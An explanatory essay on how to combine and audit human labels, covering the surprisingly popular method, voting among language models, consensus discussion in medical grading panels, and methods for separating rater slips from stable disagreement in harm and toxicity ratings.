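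The gain varied by subject. Three groups of 51, 32 and 33 people at American universities judged whether each of 50 cities was its state's capital, and the method made 48% fewer errors than their majority votes. When 39 online workers answered 80 general-knowledge questions, it made 14% fewer. Those workers mostly expected others to split about evenly, so their predictions seldom gave a reason to reject the majority answer. Their average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of items in the other studies.

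The choice of questions favoured the method by giving it many majority errors to correct. The capitals study paired every state with its most populous city, which is easily mistaken for the capital. For the general-knowledge study, the researchers ran pilots and picked questions so that the pilot majority was wrong on 39 of the 80. On ordinary labelling, where the majority errs less often, the method would have fewer chances to help and more chances to overturn a correct vote.

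The art study shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter, even when the voters are experts. Gallery managers and other art professionals judged whether twentieth-century works were worth more than $30,000. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time.

Most artworks are cheap, so it was sensible for the professionals to guess low when they didn't recognise a piece. But when everyone relies on the same general fact, a majority vote counts that fact once per person, and the few who recognise the work are outvoted. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

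In the test closest to professional labelling, 25 dermatologists judged photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and biopsies supplied the correct answers. The method agreed with the correct answers more closely than majority voting did, as measured by kappa, as in each of the other studies.

### Later tests

Forecasting is a harder test because nobody in the crowd can know the answer yet. Each week of the 2017 season, Lee and colleagues asked 100 new online participants to predict that week's American football games, 256 games in total. They applied the method to those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", an average of 18 people a week. It appeared to get 174 games right, compared with 172.5 for the majority, counting a tie as half. The results for all participants were much weaker.

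In *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi report a coding error and lower the method's total to 170, slightly below the majority's, which erases its narrow win. One of their examples shows that a small difference can overturn a vote. Forecasters expected 20% of people to pick the Cleveland Browns and 22% did, so the method picked the Browns, who lost. Even in the week with the most self-described experts, 33, a difference of two percentage points was less than one vote.

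*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three further studies, all preregistered. They used knowledge quizzes to identify experts instead of relying only on self-assessment.

| Forecasters | Events | Majority right | Surprisingly popular right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
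| Students with the best quiz scores | same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| All online workers | 110 US election races | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Workers who called themselves experts | same races | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Workers with the best quiz scores | same races | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball and betting fans | 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The results for people with tested knowledge were all gains, but small ones: 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games. Among self-described experts, there was a loss of six races. These results fit the idea that knowledgeable people can better judge what others know, but they don't establish it. A published statistical forecast for the same events beat every figure in the table. Changing how votes are counted can't add relevant information that the crowd lacks.

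Small studies can easily miss a real benefit. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with ideal raters, the method was almost always right in large crowds, while the majority was right 86% of the time. But only about 40% of simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 people found a statistically significant advantage for the method.

On factual questions, the newer results are better. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) keeps the prediction question but uses it less drastically. Each person states how probable it is that a statement is true and what probability others will give on average. The further apart the two numbers are, the more weight the person gets. Someone who says 80% and expects others to average 50% counts six times as much as someone who says 60% and expects 55%.

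They tested this on 500 school science statements with 459 people. After an adjustment that moved forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, the weighted forecast scored 6.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a simple average with the same adjustment. It beat all the rival methods at the four harder difficulty levels but not at the easiest, where nearly everyone knows the answer and there are few hidden experts to find.

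Hosseini and colleagues extended the original method to rankings. Four items have 24 possible orders, and hardly anyone could predict what share of people would choose each, so the researchers asked people for their own top choice or ranking and the one they expected to be most common. They then compared the items two at a time. In an experiment with 720 online participants on geography, films and artworks, their method recovered the true order more accurately than standard voting rules that ignore predictions. It worked even where the votes and the predictions were each no better than random guesses.

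### When language models vote

The surprisingly popular rule does less well in theory when the voters are language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimates from past answers how often one model's choice goes with another's, instead of asking the models for predictions. It shuffles the answer options so that none starts with an advantage, and assumes that models err independently and do at least as well as guessing. Under those conditions, it proves that the rule gives the correct answer no larger an expected lead than a majority vote does. In a simulation with two options and four voters whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%, the majority was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

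They give an example with two models that are always right and two that guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at 2 to 2, and the surprisingly popular rule picks the wrong answer. The reliable models always agree, so the rule expects their agreement and gives it little weight, while it gives more weight to the guessers' agreement because that is unexpected. In the Philadelphia case, the rule corrects a shared belief that favours one answer. There is no such belief in this example, and the rule instead penalises the models that are reliable.

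Ai and colleagues conclude that language models have much less of the systematic bias that makes the method useful for people. But the overlapping errors of Kohli's nine models suggest that shared mistakes remain common, as does Ai and colleagues' own test on hard exam questions. They selected questions on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17.2% of these. The best of their new weighting methods, which use the correlations between models' answers, was right on 24.8%, so most of the shared errors remained.

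### Dissent as evidence

None of the experiments with people involved labels for harmful content or AI answers, so the size of any benefit for those labels is unknown. The weighted form of the method could also pick the wrong answer. Suppose 19 of 20 raters give the right answer and each expects 5% of people to disagree. Their weights of 0.05 each add up to 0.95. One rater with an eccentric view, who expects 98% to disagree, has a weight of 0.98 and wins. An expert who knows that the others have missed something could also expect 98% to disagree, so the prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two.

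Most outvoted raters are wrong. In the batch where a fifth of the items are hard, five raters split 3 to 2 on about 36% of items, and the two dissenters are right in 35% of those splits. A lone dissenter is right in 15% of the 4 to 1 splits. If the developer sided with the minority in every 3 to 2 split, accuracy would fall from 80% to 69%, slightly worse than asking a single rater. In 3 to 2 splits on the hard items, the dissenters would be right 60% of the time, so reversing the vote improves accuracy only if the developer has a separate reason to think an item is hard.

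That reason has to come from the case itself, such as a test result or a line in the instructions. Some medical panels have overturned their own vote after discussing such a reason. For the fasting plans, the reason was the policy's clause about warnings, which would have made "safe" the right label no matter how many raters had chosen it.

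## Does discussing a case until everyone agrees beat a vote?

A vote counts Dev's answer of "safe" but not his reason for it. In a discussion, he can point to the policy's clause about warnings, and Ana, Ben and Carla can read it and change their minds. With the surprisingly popular method, his prediction can only suggest that he may know something they don't. But in a discussion, a persuasive colleague can also talk a correct majority out of its answer.

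Suppose three raters judge questions with two possible answers, each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. They split 2 to 1 on 48% of the items. The majority is right on 38.4% of all items and wrong on 9.6%, a ratio of four to one. Discussing the split items therefore beats the vote only if it corrects wrong majorities at more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones. If discussion corrects half of the wrong majorities and overturns a tenth of the right ones, accuracy rises by about 1 percentage point. If it corrects half of the wrong majorities but overturns a fifth of the right ones, accuracy falls by about 3 points. All three raters are wrong on another 0.8% of items, and a panel that discusses only split items will miss those errors.

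### Who has the last word

Having a senior rater rule on disputed cases openly relies on one person's judgment. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, screened for retinal damage caused by diabetes. Three eye doctors graded each photograph. If they didn't all agree, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience decided the grade. A consultant could therefore overrule two doctors who had given the same grade.

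When a panel talks until it is unanimous, the most senior, fluent or stubborn member may decide the answer, even though nobody can be outvoted and the procedure isn't meant to depend on any one person.

Raters can also read each other's reasons and then answer again in private. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes it as several rounds of questionnaires in which experts give and justify their answers without learning who the others are. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to rank. But a facilitator summarises the answers and filters out reasons that seem irrelevant, and so can influence the result without voting. If the rounds end without agreement, somebody has to take a vote or leave the case open.

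### What discussion added to three specialists' votes

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much a panel's grades after discussion differed from its majority vote. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, on a scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative (the most advanced stage). They first graded alone, then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three agreed. The results cover the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade fully.

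The table compares the grades from before the discussion with the final consensus. It also includes grades from three ophthalmologists (general eye doctors), who saw the same photographs but took no part in the discussion. The kappa is weighted for ordered scales, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

| Grades before discussion | Share caught of the cases that the consensus called moderate or worse | Weighted kappa with the consensus |
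|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 0.82 |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 0.80 |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 0.91 |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 0.91 |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 0.87 |

Voting caught more cases of moderate or worse disease than any specialist alone, but it missed 25 of the 210 (11.9%) that the panel identified after discussion. The majority had called 22 of those 25 images free of disease. Discussion also moved 10 images from moderate or worse to a lower grade. Across the whole scale, it changed 113 of the 1,813 majority grades (about 6%), raising 97 and lowering 16.

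Adding more voters did not work as well as discussion. According to counts in the paper's supplement, the majority vote of all six doctors caught 84.8% of the moderate or worse cases, fewer than the majority vote of the three specialists.

The specialists spent much of the discussion on marks that looked like disease. Dust on a lens can resemble a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and the same speck may turn up in many photographs. They also had to tell microaneurysms from small haemorrhages, a distinction that can decide whether an eye counts as mild or moderate. Discussion also revealed that some specialists had been applying the wrong rule for a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina. They had been counting fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the protocol allowed. A vote count would not have shown this, just as the votes on the fasting plans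 couldn't show that three raters had misread the policy.

Krause and colleagues also examined the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus. A retina specialist reviewed each one and assigned a likely reason for the difference. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, artefacts such as dust for 20%, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages for 16%. The missed microaneurysms nearly always made the vote too mild (63 of 69 images), while the artefacts mostly made it too severe (33 of 39). These figures don't isolate the effect of discussion, because the ophthalmologists also had less specialised training than the panel that produced the consensus.

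### The panel supplied its own answer key

The 11.9% is a share of the cases in the final consensus, which the same three specialists had produced. Whenever discussion changed a majority grade, the study counted the old grade as wrong. Discussion therefore couldn't score worse than the vote, even if it often changed correct grades to incorrect ones. If specialist C had persuaded the other two that dust was a microaneurysm, the results would count the image as a case the vote had missed.

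C's first grades were the closest to the consensus. C may have been the most careful of the three or the most persuasive, and the published figures fit both explanations.

Some grades also changed because the specialists adopted new conventions. The specialists found that the written definitions didn't always separate one grade from the next. For instance, an image with many haemorrhages could be moderate or severe. They agreed on more precise boundaries and applied them, so an earlier grade that fell on the other side of a boundary wasn't necessarily a mistake when the specialist gave it.

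Still, most of the 25 extra cases were probably real. Discussion should be good at correcting missed lesions, since one person can point to the spot and the others can look. Most grades went up, which fits this explanation but would also fit a panel that tends to give in to its most cautious member.

The choice of answer key affected how much an AI system appeared to improve. Krause and colleagues scored an older and a newer model by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the score rose from 0.952 to 0.986 with the specialists' majority vote as the key, and from 0.942 to 0.986 with their consensus as the key. The researchers had used consensus grades for another 3,737 images to choose the newer model's settings. They had also given it sharper images and more training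 data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the consensus grades alone.

### Checks from outside the panel

Dementia research offers a better test, because an examination of the brain after death can confirm the diagnosis. *Validation of Consensus Panel Diagnosis in Dementia* (Gabel, Foster and colleagues, 2010) used 45 patients whose Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia had been confirmed in this way. Experts and trainees diagnosed them from written summaries, brain scans or both, first alone and then in panels that followed a modified Delphi procedure. According to *Dementia Diagnosis*, Alzforum's news report on the study, panels were more accurate than individuals only when their members differed in opinion and training. This is consistent with the effect of shared errors, since members who all overlook the same thing can do little to correct one another.

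In breast screening, two readers often examine each mammogram separately, and a vote can't settle a 1 to 1 split. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed two years of meetings at one screening unit, where staff discussed 815 women whose readers had disagreed. The staff recalled 312 of them for further tests and found 40 cancers. Recalling all 815 would have caught the same 40, along with any cancers among the other 503, but it would have meant 503 more recalls. The meetings therefore reduced unnecessary tests but risked missing cancers in the women who weren't recalled.

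Consensus meetings probably dismiss some real cancers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. In both, these cancers were more common among women whose cases a consensus meeting had dismissed than among women whom both readers had initially cleared. Some difference is expected even if the meetings work well, because one reader had seen something suspicious in the dismissed cases, but some of those suspicions may have been right.

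The test closest to ordinary labelling comes from Schaekermann and colleagues, who recruited 316 online workers. One task was to decide whether a sentence states that a person lived or died in a certain place, and 25 of the sentences had an answer key based on official guidelines. Workers answered alone, discussed their disagreements by text chat in groups of up to three, and then answered again in private. Their answers were significantly more accurate after discussion. Two small comparison groups reconsidered their answers without discussion; one (26 people) saw how others had voted and the other (24 people) did not. Neither group improved detectably, so the gain seems to come from hearing reasons.

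This is good evidence that discussion makes individual raters more accurate. It doesn't show that discussion beats a vote, because the researchers scored each worker's own answer and never compared the groups' conclusions with a majority vote on the first answers. They also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which would raise the scores if workers mainly chose that option for the sentences they found hardest.

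### Pressure to agree

Discussion can raise agreement without raising confidence. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with memory complaints, first separately and then in a meeting. Their agreement rose from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence, 85% before the meeting, did not rise. With only 11 patients, this is only suggestive. We would expect experts who convinced one another with new evidence to become more confident, but not experts who gave way for the sake of agreement. Still, confidence is a poor check on whether a discussion changed minds for good reasons. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research by Nemeth in which jurors who had to be unanimous argued more, changed their minds more often and felt more confident in the verdict.

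Schaekermann and colleagues tested for groupthink, the tendency to suppress dissent in order to agree. Of 136 three-person groups that began with a 2 to 1 split, about half ended with all three members on the majority's original answer. The researchers take this as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes both groups in which the lone dissenter persuaded the other two and groups that never agreed, so the result doesn't show how often one person persuaded two. It also doesn't show whether the groups that followed the majority were right to do so.

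Several features of the experiment made it easier to dissent. Workers were strangers of equal rank, had invented names, gave their final answers without seeing anyone else's, and could call a case irresolvable. But the researchers offered a bonus for each case that the whole group answered correctly, which discouraged workers from holding out alone. A junior doctor risks more by disagreeing with a consultant than these workers did by disagreeing with each other, so the results may understate the pressure to agree in a hospital panel.

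### Disagreements that discussion doesn't settle

In their other task, Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers whether product reviews were sarcastic, using reviews on which five earlier raters had split 3 to 2. They counted a disagreement in either task as resolved only if everyone in the group settled on the same one of the two labels. Groups were less likely to resolve a disagreement when more of their members blamed it on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. After discussion, 43% of workers on the sarcasm task named a vague definition as a cause, compared with 28% on the task with sentences about places.

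But the sarcasm cases weren't significantly harder to resolve than the factual ones once the researchers controlled for these causes of disagreement. The reason raters disagree about an item may matter more than whether the question sounds subjective. Some workers settled a factual case by rereading the definition, and others settled a sarcasm case because one of them had missed the joke.

Agreement didn't guarantee a correct answer. Among resolved cases with a known answer, groups were more likely to be right when members thought the disagreement came from missing context, and less likely when they thought the case needed more expertise. In the latter cases, a senior rater's ruling would probably help more than further discussion. Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were also less likely to agree, and less likely to be right if they did. This surprised the researchers, since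 people usually consider equal participation good. One possible explanation is that in an easy case one member explains an overlooked detail and the others concede in a few words.

These patterns come mostly from repeated discussions of the ten most ambiguous items in each task, so other texts could produce different ones.

### Would another panel reach the same answer?

If the strongest personality decided most cases, panels with different members should reach different conclusions. In *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues (2019) had five panels of three retina specialists settle the grades of the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. Members of the other four worked remotely, reviewing each disputed image in turn until they agreed. Two of the remote panels also used a rubric with questions about specific features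 of the image.

In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, the remote panels' grades matched those of the panel that had met, with weighted kappas between 0.921 and 0.963. Dominant individuals probably didn't determine the grades, because five of them are unlikely to have all pushed their colleagues the same way by chance. The panels could still have agreed on a wrong grade, since specialists with similar training can share a mistake. The panels that used the rubric also needed fewer rounds to agree, perhaps because it is easier to settle whether a photograph shows a haemorrhage than whether the disease is "severe".

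A majority vote can be just as repeatable. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) compared three procedures on photographs of 129 eyes: two readers with a senior adjudicator, a majority of three or more readers, and a single reader. They ran each procedure twice with experienced readers. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for all three and highest for the majority vote. But the majority vote left 11% of the images without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other two procedures, so the researchers recommended adjudication. Like the remote study, this one measured repeatability, not accuracy.

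### What an adjudicated label should keep

Developers of medical AI follow no common procedure for labelling data. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined studies of 36 eye-imaging systems that regulators had approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Those studies used 167 datasets to measure diagnostic accuracy. One person had labelled 17% of the datasets, two people 26%, and three or more 25%. The studies didn't report the number for the remaining third. When raters disagreed, different studies used a majority vote, discussion, repeated review in turn, or a senior clinician's ruling.

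In a few of the single-rater studies, an adjudicator reviewed only the images on which the AI system and the rater disagreed. This can raise the system's score but never lower it, because every disagreement already counts as an error by the system and the adjudicator can only remove errors.

A reader can't detect such problems from the final labels alone. Krause and colleagues published a table of the grades before and after discussion, so readers can count the 97 that went up and the 16 that went down. *Dementia ascertainment in India and development of nation‐specific cutoffs* gives a simple rule for cases that stay disputed. Three clinicians rated each person separately, and a panel reviewed the disagreements. If the panel couldn't agree, the researchers recorded the majority rating and flagged the case as still disputed.

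For the fasting plan, a full record might look like this, supposing that Ana and Ben changed their minds and Carla did not:

| What to record | Entry for the fasting plan |
|---|---|
| First answers, given separately | Harmful: Ana, Ben, Carla. Safe: Dev, Eva |
| Procedure | Written discussion, then a private second answer |
| Second answers | Safe: Ana, Ben, Dev, Eva. Harmful: Carla |
| Reason for the changes | The policy permits such plans if they include a warning |
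| Remaining objection | Carla: the warning comes after the plan, where a user may miss it |
| Changes to the instructions | None |
| Label and who decided it | Safe, by a 4 to 1 majority, flagged as disputed |

The first answers have to be stored before anyone talks, because people may later misremember what they thought. The entry on instructions matters when a panel redraws a definition, as the retina specialists did, because items labelled earlier may then need to be reviewed. If a senior rater had ruled instead, the last row would name that person, so a developer could check how many labels depend on one person's judgement. The flag makes it possible to find a case that discussion has failed to settle, though people still have to decide what the system should do with it. Carla may have misread the policy, or she may have fairly read a vague one, and a later reviewer can check which only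 if someone has written down her objection.

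## How can a rater's mistake be told from a legitimate difference?

Carla still objected to the fasting plan after the discussion, so the dataset flags the case as disputed. A developer using the dataset has to know whether her vote is an error to remove or a view to keep. The vote alone can't show which, so the developer needs more evidence, which could come from asking her again a month later, asking for her reasons, or changing the instructions.

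### Five sources of a split

A slip is a passing error by someone who knows the right answer. In an example from Chew and colleagues, a rater marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one time and false another, perhaps because they are tired.

An unclear instruction leads raters to answer different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if a form asks whether an AI answer is "helpful" without defining the word, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for steps to take. The item being judged can also be ambiguous. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could grammatically describe either the bird or the cage.

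Raters with unequal knowledge keep disagreeing however often they are asked. For example, a rater with medical training says it is true that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and one without it says this is false. Finally, raters can differ in their values. Two people may read the fasting plan the same way and have the same medical knowledge, yet disagree about whether an AI system should help an adult take that risk.

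Each source calls for a different test:

| Source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Show the rater the same item later, without the first answer | The rater changes the answer |
| Unclear instruction | Define the disputed word and collect new ratings | The split shrinks on every item that depends on that word |
| Ambiguous item | Ask each rater what the item means | Raters who chose different labels describe different meanings |
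| Unequal knowledge | Give every rater the missing fact | Those who lacked it change their answers |
| Difference of values | Ask which facts and which rule each rater relied on | Raters agree on both and still choose different labels, here and on similar items |

A split that survives a new definition isn't necessarily about values, because the new definition may be as vague as the old one. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. The study's researchers concluded that the definition needed to be clearer.

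Patterns across many raters offer another clue. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, and traits such as education and past experience of toxic content helped to explain who disagreed about what. Random slips would not produce this pattern. It could still come from differences in knowledge or in how people read the question, so a link with raters' backgrounds does not by itself show that their values differ.

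### What repeat rating can measure

Having raters answer the same items twice gives an estimate of how much disagreement comes from slips. Suppose raters answering yes-or-no questions contradict themselves on 20% of repeated items and each other on 36% of items. Suppose also that each rater has a stable view of each item, that slips are independent, and that every answer has the same chance e of being a slip.

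Suppose each answer independently has probability e of being a slip. A rater who answers the same question twice gives contradictory answers when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, e is about 0.11, or roughly one answer in nine.

Two raters who share a stable view also disagree only when exactly one of them slips, again 20% of the time. Two raters with opposite views disagree unless exactly one slips, so 80% of the time. If s is the share of pairs with opposite views, then

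0.36 = 0.80s + 0.20(1 − s)

which gives s = 0.16/0.60, or about 27%.

Out of 100 pairs, about 27 hold opposite views. About 21 of these visibly disagree, and the rest match by accident. The other 73 share a view, but about 15 of them disagree because of a slip. So roughly two fifths of the observed disagreements are noise. Subtracting 20% from 36% would understate the share of pairs with opposite views, at only 16%, because slips hide disagreement as well as create it.

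The estimated share of opposite views depends heavily on the assumption that raters slip at the same rate on every item. Suppose raters never contradict themselves on half of the items and do so 40% of the time on the other half. In a large pool of raters, the same two averages would then fit any share of opposite views from 16% to 36%. The share would be 16% if all the stable differences were on the first half, and 36% if raters divided evenly on the second. A developer therefore has to have raters repeat contested items as well as easy ones.

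The calculation also works only if raters have forgotten their first answer. If they remember it and repeat it, they will look more consistent than they are, and the calculation will overstate the stable differences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings and repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater. That is a small number for judging one rater, since with 20 repeats, a self-contradiction rate of 20% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A careful rater and a careless one can easily get the same score. Pooling the repeats from 50 such raters lowers the standard error to about 1 point.

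### Scoring a classifier against stable views

Gordon and colleagues use the same idea to correct test scores. They define a rater's primary label as the answer the rater would give most often if asked many times with no memory of earlier answers. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, estimates how raters' primary labels split on each item and scores a classifier against that split instead of the majority answer.

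Their main example is a collection of 1.8 million online comments, most with labels from four to ten raters, for training systems to detect abusive or "toxic" comments. It includes about 100,000 repeat ratings. The method has four steps:

1. Group the comments by how evenly raters split, since people waver more on contested comments. In each group, work out the slip rate from the rate of self-contradiction, as above.
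2. Use the slip rate to correct the split on each comment.
3. Draw ten labels for each comment at random from the corrected split.
4. Score the classifier against all of these labels.

Take a comment that six raters call toxic and four do not. In its group, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate f of 0.176. If p is the observed share of "toxic" votes, the corrected share is

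(p − f) / (1 − 2f) = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65

The correction moves the split from 60–40 to about 65–35. The majority's share grows because slips pull every split towards 50–50, but a large minority remains. When the minority's share of the labels on a comment is no larger than the slip rate, the method treats all the dissent as noise and returns the majority label.

The usual score on this task is ROC AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which Krause and colleagues also used for eye disease. Here it measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best published classifier scored 0.95, but Gordon and colleagues put the corrected figure at 0.73.

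The 0.73 is for a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer and would score a perfect 1 under ordinary testing. The score of a real classifier that Gordon and colleagues trained fell by a similar amount, from 0.973 to 0.726.

The score falls because a single verdict on a contested comment must contradict some of the raters. Removing the raters' slips didn't cause the fall, since it raises the imaginary classifier's score against every individual label from 0.697 to 0.734. Even this classifier matches only about half of the individual "toxic" judgements, because many come from raters whom the majority outvoted.

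Gordon and colleagues describe a ROC AUC of 0.73 as the best any classifier could do, but that limit applies only to classifiers that answer yes or no. A classifier that gives graded scores could exceed it by ranking a comment that 40% of raters find toxic above one that no rater does.

The size of the correction varied between tasks. The table shows the scores of the imaginary majority classifier on each:

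| Task | Measure | Scored against labels as recorded | After removing estimated slips | Slips estimated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 | Repeat ratings |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeat ratings |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% | Patterns among raters |
| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% | Patterns among raters |
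| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% | Patterns among raters |

Raters mostly agreed about word meanings and photographs, so a single label did little harm there. They often disagreed with each other about adult content but rarely contradicted themselves, which suggests that their differences were stable.

The large gain on credibility is less certain. That dataset had no repeat ratings, so Gordon and colleagues predicted each rater's labels from those of similar raters and counted wrong predictions as slips. This method treats a person with a stable but unusual view as unreliable. On adult content, where they could try both methods, the estimated slip rate was 22.6% using predictions and 5.4% using repeat ratings.

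They could check the method on 2,662 cases where one person had labelled the same comment for toxicity at least three times. They took the person's most frequent answer in each case as the true primary label and compared the scores. The correction moved accuracy 27% closer to the right value and ROC AUC 36% closer, but most of the error remained.

### Asking raters to judge their own labels

A repeat rating shows that someone has changed an answer but not why. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs from the collection by Nie and colleagues and had to explain each label in a sentence. They could choose more than one of the three labels (follows, contradicts or neutral), and they wrote 1,933 explanations in total.

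At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors.

Most of the variation remained after the researchers removed the errors. The average sentence pair had 1.76 different labels before the second round and 1.50 after the removal. But the pairs came from a collection of contested items, so neither the error rate nor the amount of variation should be expected to hold for ordinary data.

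In one pair of sentences, the first says that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater labelled the second sentence as following from the first, but in the second round all four people, including that rater, rejected the explanation for the label. Another rater chose "contradiction" because the text says cents, not dollars. That rater also withdrew the label, but two of the other three accepted the explanation. The rule counts both labels as errors, although "contradiction" may be a defensible label that the rater withdrew too readily.

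The check also misses mistakes when a rater is wrong but doesn't change their mind. Requiring at least two of the three other raters to accept each explanation would leave 642 labels instead of 749. That stricter test would catch more of these mistakes, but it would also bring back the majority vote and its risk of discarding a minority that is right.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether software could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of the top 100 labels were real errors, along with each method's average precision. This score is higher when errors come earlier in the ranking and reaches 100 if they all come first.

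| How the method ranked labels | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| By how improbable a small language model found each label during training | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| By GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 46 | 31.3 |
| By how few of the four raters had given the label | 42 | 40.8 |
| By how few approvals the other raters gave the explanations | 47 | 46.5 |

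GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the human judgements did, but these were only 36% of all the errors, and it ranked the full list less well. Ranking by the number of raters and using the small model to break ties gave the best result, an average precision of 50.4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models could do.

Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most likely to be errors, 54 weren't errors. At least 43 of those 54 were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid answer, so the method often flagged legitimate variation as error. Counting raters has the same weakness, because a label that only one person gave looks suspicious whether it is a mistake or a valid answer that the others missed.

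When raters change their minds about a label, the people who use the data don't always find out. The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran in 2025 used only the first-round labels, so the competing systems had to predict some answers that the raters had since rejected.

### Do some answers express no view at all?

The calculation with repeat ratings assumed that every rater has a stable view, even if they sometimes record it wrongly. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this. They draw on survey research dating back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people may have had no opinion and answered out of politeness. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both happen when people rate AI answers, and that developers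 then train models on the results as if they were preferences.

In one of their examples, a person scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the AI system offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 reflected no real attitude. They picked these cases because the scores differed, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. Their wider estimates range from 20% of near-identical pairs in the main text to 55% in an appendix, where they counted far more pairs.

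They also compared prompts from *PluriHarms* that made the same request in different words. On three such pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output while suppressing automatic shutdown. That gap is hard to defend as a considered view. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably see a smaller difference between some of them.

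The study's best-known result concerns what happens when developers leave out inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis they used neither repeat ratings nor reworded prompts. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

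inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A value near 1 means the scores vary as much within a theme as in a random selection. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a thoughtful rater would score them differently.

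Suppose Dev and Ana each score five prompts about diet and five about money, with each set ranging from harmless to dangerous. Dev reads them closely and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in each set. Ana gives 90 to every diet prompt and 10 to every money prompt. Ana's inconsistency is 0, the best possible value, and Dev's is about 1.1. A filter would keep Ana and remove Dev, even if Dev would give the same scores next month. Someone who clicked at random would also score around 1, so the measure can't separate careful raters from careless ones.

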